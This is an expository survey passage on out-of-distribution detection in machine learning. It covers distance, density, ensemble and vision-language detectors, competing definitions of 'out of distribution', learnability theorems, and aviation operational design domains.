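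The inverse of Σ makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training features vary a lot. Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features, and the examples of one label have an average of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance from that average is then h₁²/4 + h₂². The point (4, 0) is farther from the average than (0, 3) in ordinary distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 16/4 = 4, compared with 3² = 9 for (0, 3). The point (0, 3) is more unusual because it is three standard deviations from the average, while (4, 0) is only two.

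The Mahalanobis distance works best if each label's features form a single oval cloud. Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid this assumption by using the distance to the k-th closest training example. Suppose a label's training examples have the values 0, 1, 9 and 10 on a single feature, and a new input has the value 5. Because 5 is their average, the input's Mahalanobis distance is zero. But its closest neighbours are 4 units away, whereas each training example has a neighbour 1 unit away.

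Nearest-neighbour methods need more memory than the Mahalanobis distance. ImageNet, the standard large benchmark, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Storing ResNet-50's features for all of them takes about 10 GB at four bytes per number, while the class averages and covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis distance take about 25 MB. Storing features for only a sample of the photographs reduces the memory needed and speeds up the search.

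A detector can also score an input by how much of its features compression loses. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the training features vary most, and the detector keeps only those. If it keeps only the first direction in the two-feature example, (4, 0) loses nothing and (0, 3) loses 3 units. The ViM method converts the size of this loss into an extra logit and compares it with the logits of the real labels.

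Other hybrids alter the features before the final layer and then compute the energy. ReAct clips unusually large values, while ASH removes some values and rescales the rest. GRAM uses statistics from many layers of the network. All these methods need access to the network's internals, which a company may not provide if it offers the model only through an online interface.

### Density and reconstruction

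If the features of each label follow a bell curve, the Mahalanobis distance also measures probability density. In the example above, the logarithm of the density is 2 lower at (4, 0) than at the centre, and 4.5 lower at (0, 3). Generative models, which learn to produce images like those in the training set, can estimate density for whole images without assuming a bell curve. However, Li and colleagues note that these models can assign a higher density to OOD images than to familiar ones.

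A generative model can also be used to reconstruct images. The detector hides part of an image or adds noise to it, has the model restore it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. A model trained only on familiar images should restore those more faithfully than unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant called MoodCat, which masks random parts of the image and fills them in to match the classifier's label. If a classifier of digits labels a shoe as a 7, the filled-in image should look more like a 7 and less like the shoe.

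These methods require a second model. Several of the surveyed methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, so checking one input may take many runs of a large network.

### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is several networks trained separately for the same task, often on the same data but from different random starting points. Their disagreement can help separate two sources of uncertainty, which Valdenegro-Toro calls data uncertainty and model uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the examples, such as a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Model uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, so more examples should reduce it.

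The usual way to split uncertainty into a data part and a model part uses entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one label has all the probability and 1 bit when two labels are equally likely. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble members' average prediction. The data part is the average of the members' entropies, and the model part is the total minus the data part.

| Predictions of two members | Total | Data part | Model part |
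|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Both pairs have an average prediction of (0.5, 0.5), so the confidence of the average is the same for both. The model part differs because the members of the lower pair confidently disagree. Networks may disagree this way on an unfamiliar input, since training gave them no shared answer for it. But they can also make the same mistake on such an input, and then the model part stays low.

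An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much compute to train and run as one network. Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute to train because it uses only one network, but it still runs that network several times per input, switching off random units each time.

### Training on sample outliers

Developers who can retrain the classifier may give it examples of outliers. A method called outlier exposure trains it to spread its probability evenly over the labels for such inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* contrasts this with Liu and colleagues' approach, which instead creates a gap in energy. Their training penalty has two parts, each averaged over the relevant images:

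max(0, E(familiar) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(outlier))²

The developer chooses the limits m_in and m_out. Suppose m_in is −10 and m_out is −6. A familiar image with an energy of −8 adds a penalty of 2² = 4 because its energy is 2 above m_in. An outlier with an energy of −11 adds 5² = 25 because its energy is 5 below m_out.

Liu and colleagues applied this to their CIFAR-10 classifier, using outliers from a large collection of small web images. The average FPR at 95% fell from 33% to 3%, compared with 9% for outlier exposure. The method adds no computation at run time beyond calculating the energy. It requires a suitable set of outliers, although some methods generate artificial ones from the training data.

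Training a detector on example outliers can also make it look better than it is. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examines detectors that learn how to combine scores from different layers by comparing familiar images with OOD ones. If the test images come from the same OOD dataset, the detector may have learned to recognise that dataset instead of unfamiliar images in general. Testing on held-out images from it does not solve this, so the researchers held out entire datasets. Across a series of detectors, the usual test results improved, but the results on held-out datasets did not. Liu and colleagues avoided this particular problem by taking their training outliers and test images from different collections.

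### Pretrained features and label names

OpenAI trained CLIP, a vision-language model, on images paired with captions. CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest, so operators can change the labels without retraining the model.

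The MCM detector divides each similarity by a temperature, applies the softmax and takes the highest probability. Like ordinary softmax confidence, this leaves no share for "none of these". A method called NegLabel adds one by including negative labels, which are names of things outside the operator's list:

score = A / (A + N)

A is the sum of exp(similarity/τ) over the operator's labels, N is the same sum over the negative labels, and τ is the temperature. Suppose τ is 0.01 and a photograph of a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, has a similarity of 0.25 with "electric ray" and 0.20 with "goldfish". If these are the operator's only labels, the MCM score is 0.99. If "Denison barb" is a negative label with a similarity of 0.27, the NegLabel score is 0.12. A low score shows that the image does not fit the operator's labels, but CLIP's training captions may well have included Denison barbs.

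Detection depends heavily on the choice of negative labels. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models on photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Without negative labels, the best scores had an average FPR at 95% of 78%. Adding words chosen for being unlike the ImageNet labels reduced this to 75%. Using 20 close relatives of each label, suggested by a language model, reduced it to 59%. Using the correct names of the OOD objects, which an operator would not know in advance, reduced it to 14%. The models' features could therefore separate most of the images when the detector was given the right labels.

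Developers can also keep CLIP's image features fixed and train only a new final layer, called a linear probe. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) compared a linear probe with a fully trained ResNet-18 and with CLIP using only label names. On photographs of textures, with other kinds of texture as the OOD images, the AUROC was 0.60 for CLIP with label names, 0.72 for ResNet-18 and 0.81 for the probe. Averaging the probabilities of all three models gave 0.78, which was worse than the probe alone, but the average had the highest AUROC in 9 of the 12 comparisons reported for these models. Averaging needs two network runs per image, because the probe and CLIP share their image features.

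### What each detector needs

| Detector | Needed before use | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, maximum logit or energy | A trained classifier | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance | Access to features and one pass over the training data | A small calculation |
| Nearest neighbours | The same, plus stored training features | A search through the stored features |
| Density or reconstruction | A trained generative model | One or many runs of that model |
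| Ensemble | Several trained networks | One run per network |
| Outlier training with energy | Retraining and sample outliers | Almost none |
| Vision-language model | A pretrained model and label names | One run of that model |

The ranking of these methods by how well they detect OOD inputs changes from one test to the next, so we can't assume that the ones that need the least computation will do as well as the others.

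### No consistent winner

Recent comparisons give reason to doubt that a detector's effectiveness on a benchmark will carry over to deployment, though researchers often assume it will (*SABRE*, 2026). *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tested 22 scores on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet. It used CLIP to sort the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by how much they differed from the training data.

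For VGG-13, an older image network, energy and maximum logit were most often among the best on near OOD data. On far OOD data, scores based on the geometry of the features did better, such as an input's distance from the boundary between labels. For vision transformers, a newer type of network, scores that measure what compression loses were among the best in every group. Scores based on probabilities were best at finding errors on familiar images for both types of network.

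The study also covered 47 ImageNet classifiers and eight OOD datasets, or 376 combinations. Mahalanobis++, a version of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales every set of features to the same length, was the best score most often, but in only 34% of combinations. The original version was best in 6%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to use the geometry of a classifier's features, without OOD data, to predict which scores would suit it. Their program learned from VGG-13 networks, then shortlisted about eight of 22 scores for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks. The gap between the best score on the list and the best of all 22 was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single score. However, a random list of the same length did almost as well for the ImageNet classifiers, and better for the vision transformers. An operator would also need OOD examples to identify the best score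 on the list.

How a network was trained also affects how well detectors work on it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different methods. SCALE, which adjusts the features and then computes the energy, had the best average rank, 5.15, but its performance varied widely between versions. The particular pairing of detector and network explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. Average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly.

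The study also shows how different the targets of these detectors are. The table gives the AUROC for three scores on three tasks.

| Score | Correct vs wrong answers on familiar images | Correctly classified familiar images vs OOD | Misclassified familiar images vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

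Softmax confidence often fails to separate misclassified familiar images from OOD images because both tend to have low confidence. GRAM separates familiar from OOD images equally well whether or not the classifier was right, but it is no better than chance at finding errors on familiar images. An operator who replaced confidence with GRAM could no longer catch those errors.

Changes in appearance can also mislead detectors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet from OpenOOD, a public benchmark, in which SCALE had an average AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for softmax confidence. When the benchmark added familiar objects in altered conditions or styles and counted them as in-distribution, these figures fell to 0.77 and 0.67. The classifier's accuracy also dropped, from 76% to 54%, so some of the additional rejections would have prevented errors.

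OOD test images often come from a different source than the training images, so a detector can separate the two using differences that have nothing to do with the objects shown. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this by searching ImageNet's own validation set, where they found 655 mislabelled photographs of things outside its 1,000 classes. With their most accurate classifier and the best of 21 detectors for each OOD dataset, the FPR at 95% was 1.2% on a set of plant photographs, 17% on NINCO, a hand-checked benchmark, and 65% on the new images. No combination of the eight conventional classifiers and 21 detectors got below 64% on the new images. The test is unusually hard because people had already mistaken these objects for members of the 1,000 classes, but a classifier is also likely to mislabel such lookalikes.

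Results can be even worse outside image recognition. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings on models that predict material properties. The median AUROC of every detector that did not learn from labelled examples was within 0.01 of chance. Distance scores did best, but their average AUROC was only 0.55 even when the best one was chosen separately for each setting.

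## When "out of distribution" has a definite meaning

Detectors that do well on one benchmark often do badly on another, partly because researchers use "out of distribution" for different things. Formally, test data are in-distribution if their inputs X and correct answers Y follow the same joint distribution P(X, Y) as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. This definition compares two distributions, but a detector usually receives one input at a time. To apply the phrase to a single input, researchers have to add to the definition, and they do so in different ways.

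### Four uses of one phrase

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) identifies three meanings of OOD in the datasets that researchers use to test detectors: semantic shift (which the paper calls novelty), covariate shift and adversarial attack. A fourth meaning is that an input has low probability density under the training distribution.

| Use | What makes the input OOD | Example for a classifier of cats and dogs | Can the classifier be right? |
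|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic shift | Its correct label is not available | A photograph of a frog | No |
| Covariate shift | It looks different, but its label is still valid | A sketch of a dog | Yes |
| Adversarial change | Someone altered it to cause an error | A cat with imperceptible changes to its pixels | Yes, if the attack fails |
| Low density | Inputs like it are rare in the training distribution | A dog of a very rare breed | Yes |

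Low density differs from the other three because it can occur when nothing has changed. About 27 of every 10,000 draws from a standard bell curve fall more than three standard deviations from the centre, even though they come from the same distribution as the other draws.

Researchers also draw the boundaries differently. Guérin and colleagues separate adversarial attacks from covariate shift because an attacker has malicious intent, but *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts adversarial changes as covariate shift. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) puts adversarial text, biased datasets and changes of domain (such as from news to fiction) under that heading.

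*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines semantic shift more broadly, as any change in P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. This includes new classes and new rules for assigning existing ones. For example, a hospital might lower its threshold for high blood pressure. The distribution of patients' readings would stay the same, so a detector that sees only the readings couldn't detect that some of the model's labels are now wrong.

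Even more can change in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. According to *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an OOD test may differ from training in its starting situations, what the program observes, how the environment responds or what earns a reward. The OOD label alone doesn't specify which of these differ.

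Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that this ambiguity may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when it holds only in limited cases. They criticise "difference in distribution" as a definition and replace it with four types of OOD data, which they call transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They also provide a template for stating which shifts a study covers.

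Arora, Huang and He (2021) found support for this warning when they compared two kinds of detector on 14 pairs of English datasets. Detectors that estimate the density of the text did better when background features such as style or genre changed, while those based on the classifier's confidence did better when the meaning changed. A researcher who tested only one kind of shift would therefore have chosen the detector that does worse on the other.

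### The brightness test

Even a single kind of shift can lack a boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images by increasing amounts and gave them to a ResNet-34 classifier.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original images) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

At a factor of 2 the images have clearly changed, but the classifier still gets four in five right, and the figures don't establish whether the images count as OOD. Accuracy drops most between 2 and 3, but the researchers tested only whole numbers, and it would presumably fall gradually in between.

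Individual images don't follow the averages either. The classifier recognised one cat at all four levels, but mistook an unaltered image of a frog for a ship. Guérin and colleagues also show an image of a dog so overexposed that they question whether it should keep the label "dog". If it shouldn't, the covariate shift has become a semantic shift.

Testing whether a new image lies among the training images, in the strict sense of being a weighted average of them, does not reliably separate in-distribution images from out-of-distribution ones. Guérin and colleagues cite work from 2021 showing that, with as many dimensions as images have, new examples almost never pass this test. Ordinary test images fail too, which would leave only the training images as clearly in-distribution.

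Guérin and colleagues offer one unambiguous definition, under which a set of images is OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a threshold chosen by the user. With a threshold of 75%, the images at a factor of 2 are in-distribution and those at a factor of 3 are OOD. With a threshold of 85%, both sets are OOD. But this definition depends on the classifier and applies only to sets. An operator could use it to notice that a camera needs attention, but not to decide which images to reject, because the cat at a factor of 4 belongs to an OOD set and the classifier still classifies it correctly. Guérin and colleagues therefore prefer to judge monitors by the errors they catch.

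### Counting only the factors that matter

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) adopts an earlier proposal that a shift should count as OOD only if it affects a factor relevant to the task. Under this definition, a photograph of a familiar object in front of a new background is OOD for a program that names scenes but not for one that names objects, even if both programs trained on the same pictures.

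Hong and colleagues list seven factors for medical images and sort them into three groups:

- **Contextual shift:** a different type of scan or a different part of the body.
- **Semantic shift:** a disease or other target that is not among the labels.
- **Covariate shift:** a different viewing angle, image quality, scanning procedure or group of patients.

Hong and colleagues added contextual shift because the usual division into semantic and covariate shift groups very different cases together. Suppose a classifier trained on chest X-rays receives a CT slice and a low-contrast X-ray, both from patients with a lung condition that is one of its labels. Both images would count as covariate shift because the label is valid for each. But the classifier's answer for the CT slice would be meaningless, while its answer for the X-ray may well be right. They think a model should reject every input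 with contextual shift but handle slight covariate shifts.

The kind of shift matters when choosing a detector. Hong and colleagues report that the Mahalanobis distance tends to do well on contextual shift and poorly on semantic shift. In one benchmark they review, every detector did about as well as random guessing on new diseases in front-view chest X-rays. Averaging the results over all three kinds of shift would hide that failure.

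A list of factors makes the category definite, but it covers only the factors someone thought to include. A hospital that did not list surgical implants would have no grounds for calling an X-ray with a pacemaker OOD, even if the classifier's training data contained no such X-rays.

### Why low density is not enough

A program can estimate density from the data without a list of factors. However, density is an amount of probability per unit of length or volume, so it depends on how someone chose to record the input. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this dependence undermines the use of density for finding unusual inputs.

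Suppose a variable x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no value is less dense than another. Now suppose a program records y = x² instead. It loses no information, since the square root of y gives back x. But squaring pushes small values together and spreads large ones apart, so the density of y is 5 at y = 0.01 and only 0.56 at y = 0.81. The general formula for a reversible change f of a single variable is:

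density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|

Here f′(x) is the slope of f, which measures how much f stretches the values near x. A detector that rejects the 5% of inputs with the lowest density would reject different inputs depending on how they were recorded.

| Recorded value | Where the density is lowest | Inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| x | Nowhere | No basis for choosing |
| x² | Near 1 | x above 0.95 |
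| √x | Near 0 | x below 0.05 |

Le Lan and Dinh argue that, given unlimited data, a method should give the same result for an input however it is recorded, as long as the change is reversible. If a program re-encodes a photograph of a cat without loss, the photograph still shows a cat, and whether it is unusual should not change either. Density violates this principle. They show that one reversible change can make almost any continuous distribution uniform, so that every point has the same density, and another can reverse the order of the densities. These problems remain even if the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, so better density models cannot remove them.

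Some detectors use typicality instead. They check whether an input's density is close to the average for the training distribution. The idea comes from bell curves with many dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, nearly every draw lies about 100 units from the centre, so the centre is unlike a typical draw even though it has the highest density. The objection still applies to typicality, because after a change that makes the distribution uniform, every point has exactly the average density and passes the test. Li and colleagues add that the result depends on which property one measures. For example, the centre's distance from zero is highly unusual, but the average of its coordinates is ordinary.

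How unusual an input is also depends on the level of detail used to describe it. In an example adapted from Li and colleagues, half of a set of training pictures show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, with each breed equally common within its species. Each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the pictures and each cat breed 5%. A model that learns the frequency of every breed will assign any dog a probability 100 times lower than any cat. If the operator wants to detect other animals, the model should record only "dog" or "cat", which are equally common.

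Density can still be useful in a representation chosen for a reason. Dario and colleagues' runway monitor does something similar with its four image properties, but the choice of those properties determines much of what it treats as unusual.

### Comparing two explanations

Low density under the training distribution also doesn't show that an input came from a different one, because the input may be even less probable under any other distribution it could have come from. The likelihood ratio accounts for this by dividing the input's density under the alternative distribution by its density under the training distribution.

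Suppose the training distribution is N(0, 1), a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the alternative is N(2, 1), the same curve moved 2 units to the right. The logarithm of the ratio is:

−(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2 = 2x − 2

| Input | Density under N(0, 1) | Log ratio | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1.5 | 0.130 | 1 | The alternative, by a factor of 2.7 |
| x = −3 | 0.004 | −8 | The training distribution, by a factor of about 3,000 |

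A low-density detector would flag −3 first, since its density under the training distribution is 29 times lower than that of 1.5. But 1.5 fits the alternative better than the training distribution, while −3 does not. If the alternative were N(−2, 1), 1.5 would fit the training distribution better, and −3 would fit the alternative better by a factor of 55. The training data are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which input is more suspect.

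Flagging low-density inputs can also fail completely. Suppose the alternative is a narrow bell curve with the same mean as the training distribution but a tenth of its standard deviation. Nearly all of its draws lie close to 0, where the training density is highest. A low-density detector would rate them as more typical than most training examples, and its AUROC would be 0.06, far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

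Reversibly changing how the input is recorded doesn't affect the ratio, because the change divides both densities by the same amount. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods That ML Researchers Believe About OOD Detection*, argue that the likelihood ratio is therefore a principled method and not just a fix for density models that fail. The ratio alone doesn't give the probability that an input is OOD, because that also depends on how common OOD inputs are. If they make up 1% of all inputs, the probability that x = 1.5 comes from N(2, 1) is about 3%. The probability passes 50% at x = 3.3.

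Li and colleagues use the same two bell curves to show that a better model of the training data can make a worse detector. The correct model, centred on 0, ranks inputs by their distance from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC against N(2, 1) is 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the training data very badly, but its AUROC is 0.92 because it ranks inputs by how far right they are, which is the best possible order for detecting inputs from N(2, 1). They found the same pattern in features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. As they deliberately worsened a density model's fit to those features, it became steadily better at detecting photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

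### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues' main argument concerns classifiers trained only on in-distribution data. A detector can measure whether an input's features are unusual or whether the classifier is unsure of the label. Neither measurement shows whether the input came from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the detector's score can fix this.

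In one test, a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy. When the Mahalanobis distance was used to detect images of dogs as out of distribution, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. The classifier had not learned features that separate cats from dogs because its training had not required it to. A person can easily see the difference, so the images contain the information the detector lacks.

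A classifier can be confident about OOD inputs and unsure about in-distribution ones. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which makes a classifier unsure of the label even though the photographs are in-distribution. Confidence and similar scores separated these photographs from the OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

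Large networks also have these problems. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models against three OOD datasets using confidence, maximum logit, entropy and energy. With thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the detectors accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average (FPR at 95%) for all four scores. The largest model, pretrained on internet images, did better but still accepted 45–56% of OOD images when scored by confidence.

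The text experiments used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96% accurate on familiar data. The FPR at 95% was 95–96% on sentence pairs drawn from image captions and 83–88% on pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia (the second range is from the paper's table; its text gives a figure above 92%). The caption test has the same three labels as the training data, so it is closer to a covariate shift, and accepting those pairs is harmful only when BART misclassifies them.

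To estimate how well any feature-based detector could do, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a classifier trained on labelled examples of both in-distribution and OOD features. A real detector never has this advantage. They treat the oracle's error rate as error that no detector can remove. On the hardest dataset, it was still above 5% for the largest model. But the oracle is linear, so it separates the two groups with a flat boundary. A curved boundary might do better, so the oracle's error rate is only an estimate of the limit.

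Much of the remaining error came from features that were irrelevant to the shift. When Li and colleagues kept only the most relevant directions in the features, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed OOD examples to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on the others. This is the same problem as with the two bell curves, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

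More in-distribution data doesn't supply the missing information. Ensembles and related methods rely on disagreement, which shrinks as the training set grows. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a method of this type became worse at detection as they added in-distribution data.

Giving the classifier examples of outliers adds information only about inputs that resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other" but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

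Training on outliers can also reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure made a CIFAR-10 classifier better at detecting most kinds of semantic shift, but its accuracy on familiar objects in altered images was more than 10% lower than with standard training. A system that must keep working in fog may therefore need different training from one that must reject new objects. Li and colleagues conclude that developers must choose deliberately between coping with a shift and detecting it.

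### What theory rules out and what it allows

Detectors nonetheless do well on some benchmarks, so it is useful to ask when they can be expected to work. Learning theorists make this question precise by considering a collection of possible pairs, each with a training distribution and an OOD distribution. Detection is learnable for that collection if a single algorithm, given enough in-distribution examples and no OOD ones, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error rate on every pair.

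Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that detection is not learnable if the collection includes every possible pair. The problem arises when the two distributions overlap. If in-distribution inputs follow N(0, 1) and OOD inputs follow N(2, 1), the rule with the fewest errors rejects inputs above 1 when half of all inputs are OOD, but above 3.3 when 1% are. An algorithm cannot learn the right rule from any amount of training data, because the data include no information about the share of OOD inputs or where their distribution lies.

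Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap, including for models whose limited flexibility would normally guarantee that they can learn from labelled examples. For fully connected neural networks, they find that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible images of CIFAR-10's size has 7,399 digits, so the result offers little practical reassurance.

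Fang and colleagues also prove that if there are only finitely many possible training distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that, for each training distribution, a single rule can come close to the lowest error both on that distribution and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

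Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a simple example to show why a lack of overlap between training and OOD data is not enough for reliable detection. Suppose the training data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, except for one missing point, and every OOD input is exactly that point. After any number of examples, almost every point could still be the missing one. Accepting unseen points means accepting every OOD input, while rejecting them means rejecting nearly all ordinary inputs. They also prove that if 10% of inputs are OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 9% for all non-overlapping pairs of training and OOD distributions, compared with the 10% error rate from simply accepting every input.

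They then look for assumptions that make detection possible. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one can state in advance how many examples are enough, from a weaker form, where the algorithm eventually succeeds but the number of examples needed depends on the unknown distribution.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Eventually succeeds? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
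| None | No | No |
| A gap of at least a known size between training and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the training region has a known maximum width |
| One of the two densities changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the training region has a known maximum width |
| The training region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | Not with two or more dimensions | No |
| The training region is convex and its distribution has a density | Yes | No |

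When the gap is known, the algorithm draws a ball around each training example, with a radius equal to the gap, and accepts any input that falls inside a ball. No OOD input can be that close to a training example, so the algorithm never accepts one. As examples accumulate, the balls cover more of the training region, and the algorithm rejects fewer in-distribution inputs. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with its threshold set to the gap.

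For a convex region, the algorithm accepts everything inside the smallest convex shape that contains the examples. This fails if most of the training data lie on the edge of a circle. Joining any number of points on the edge gives a polygon, and new points on the edge fall just outside it. Requiring the distribution to have a density removes the problem because the edge has no area and therefore has zero probability.

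These results are compatible with the failures that Li and colleagues reported. In the dog test, the network's features for dogs and cats overlapped, so they lacked the gap that a distance-based detector needs. A network trained on more kinds of animal might create one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties such as gaps. That is plausible, but their theorems do not show that any particular deployment has these properties.

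### Language models and undisclosed training data

It is harder to say what is OOD for a language model. The obvious reference is its training data, but that data is vast and developers often don't disclose it, so outsiders usually can't check whether a question is unlike anything in it.

Vast training data do not make the category empty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that broad pretraining often helps a model in new settings, but the distribution it meets in use is still not exactly its training mixture. Even a model with very few errors on its training distribution may fail for three reasons, which are easy to illustrate with language models:

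- The training data did not cover the input, such as a question about an event that happened after the developer collected them.
- The correct answer follows a different rule, as when an election changes the answer to "Who is the prime minister?"
- The model relied on a shortcut that worked only in the training data, such as rating a film review by the director it mentions.

A detector that compares inputs with the training data might flag the question about a new event, but it would miss the question about the prime minister, which still resembles the training data. The prime minister question is also why the reference has to include the date.

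The usual definition of semantic shift doesn't apply to language models either. A classifier of cats and dogs has a fixed list of labels, so a frog is clearly out of distribution. A language model can write almost any answer, including "I don't know", so it has no fixed list that could exclude the correct answer. The operator has to name some other change, such as a new topic, language or time period.

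Training in several stages adds another ambiguity, which Li and colleagues encountered with image models. Some of their models trained first on ImageNet-21K and then on the much smaller standard set of 1,000 classes. These models detected OOD photographs much better than others of similar accuracy. But the OOD photographs came from ImageNet-21K, so they were new only relative to the last stage of training. Language models also go through several stages, and if the training data are secret, a researcher may not be able to tell whether any stage included a supposedly unfamiliar test.

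An operator can avoid this by choosing a reference that it can inspect. A bank, for example, could keep the questions on which it tested an assistant before launch, and treat a new question as OOD if its topic does not appear among them. This definition does not depend on what the model's training data contain. But it reflects only what the bank has tested, so the model may answer an OOD question correctly or get a question on a tested topic wrong.

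### Three things to specify

To call an input OOD in a way that others can check, an operator has to specify three things:

- **A reference distribution:** the dataset or process that counts as familiar, including the stage of training and the date where these matter.
- **A kind of shift:** the change that counts, such as new classes, worse image quality or a different type of scan.
- **An assumption about the alternative:** how OOD inputs will differ from familiar ones, such as a gap between their features, and where possible how common they will be.

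For the runway monitor, the reference is its training images, and the relevant shift is a change in visual conditions such as fog. The monitor relies on troublesome images being extreme in at least one of the four properties it measures. A foggy image can be, but a clear-day image of a runway with unfamiliar markings may not be, and the monitor would then accept it as in-distribution.

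## Rejecting inputs by operating rules or by likely error

An operator can decide which inputs to reject without settling what counts as similar to the training data. One option is to list the conditions in which the system may run and reject any input from outside them. Another is to reject the inputs that this particular model is likely to get wrong. A list of conditions and the correct answers are both clearer standards than similarity, whose meaning is disputed. But a program can't easily check whether an image meets the listed conditions, and nobody knows the correct answers while the system is running.

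### Operational design domains

An operational design domain (ODD) is the written list of conditions for which engineers designed a system. The idea comes from automated driving, where the list might specify motorways, daylight and dry roads. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies it to the machine learning component of an aviation system. Dario and colleagues quote a definition of the ODD as the operating conditions in which the component "is specifically designed to function as intended", including limits on environment, geography and time of day.

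EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain, which covers the whole system. For a landing aid, the operational domain might name the permitted airports and weather. The ODD adds details relevant to the model, such as the angles from which the camera may view the runway. Developers use the ODD to select and prepare training data, and operators use it to monitor the data the system receives in service.

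Because the ODD is defined first, the training data should lie inside it, but they may not cover all of it. An image can satisfy every rule and still be out-of-distribution, for example if it shows a permitted approach angle that appears in no training image.

EASA describes the 2024 paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026 EASA opened a ten-week comment period on a third issue of the concept paper. This issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

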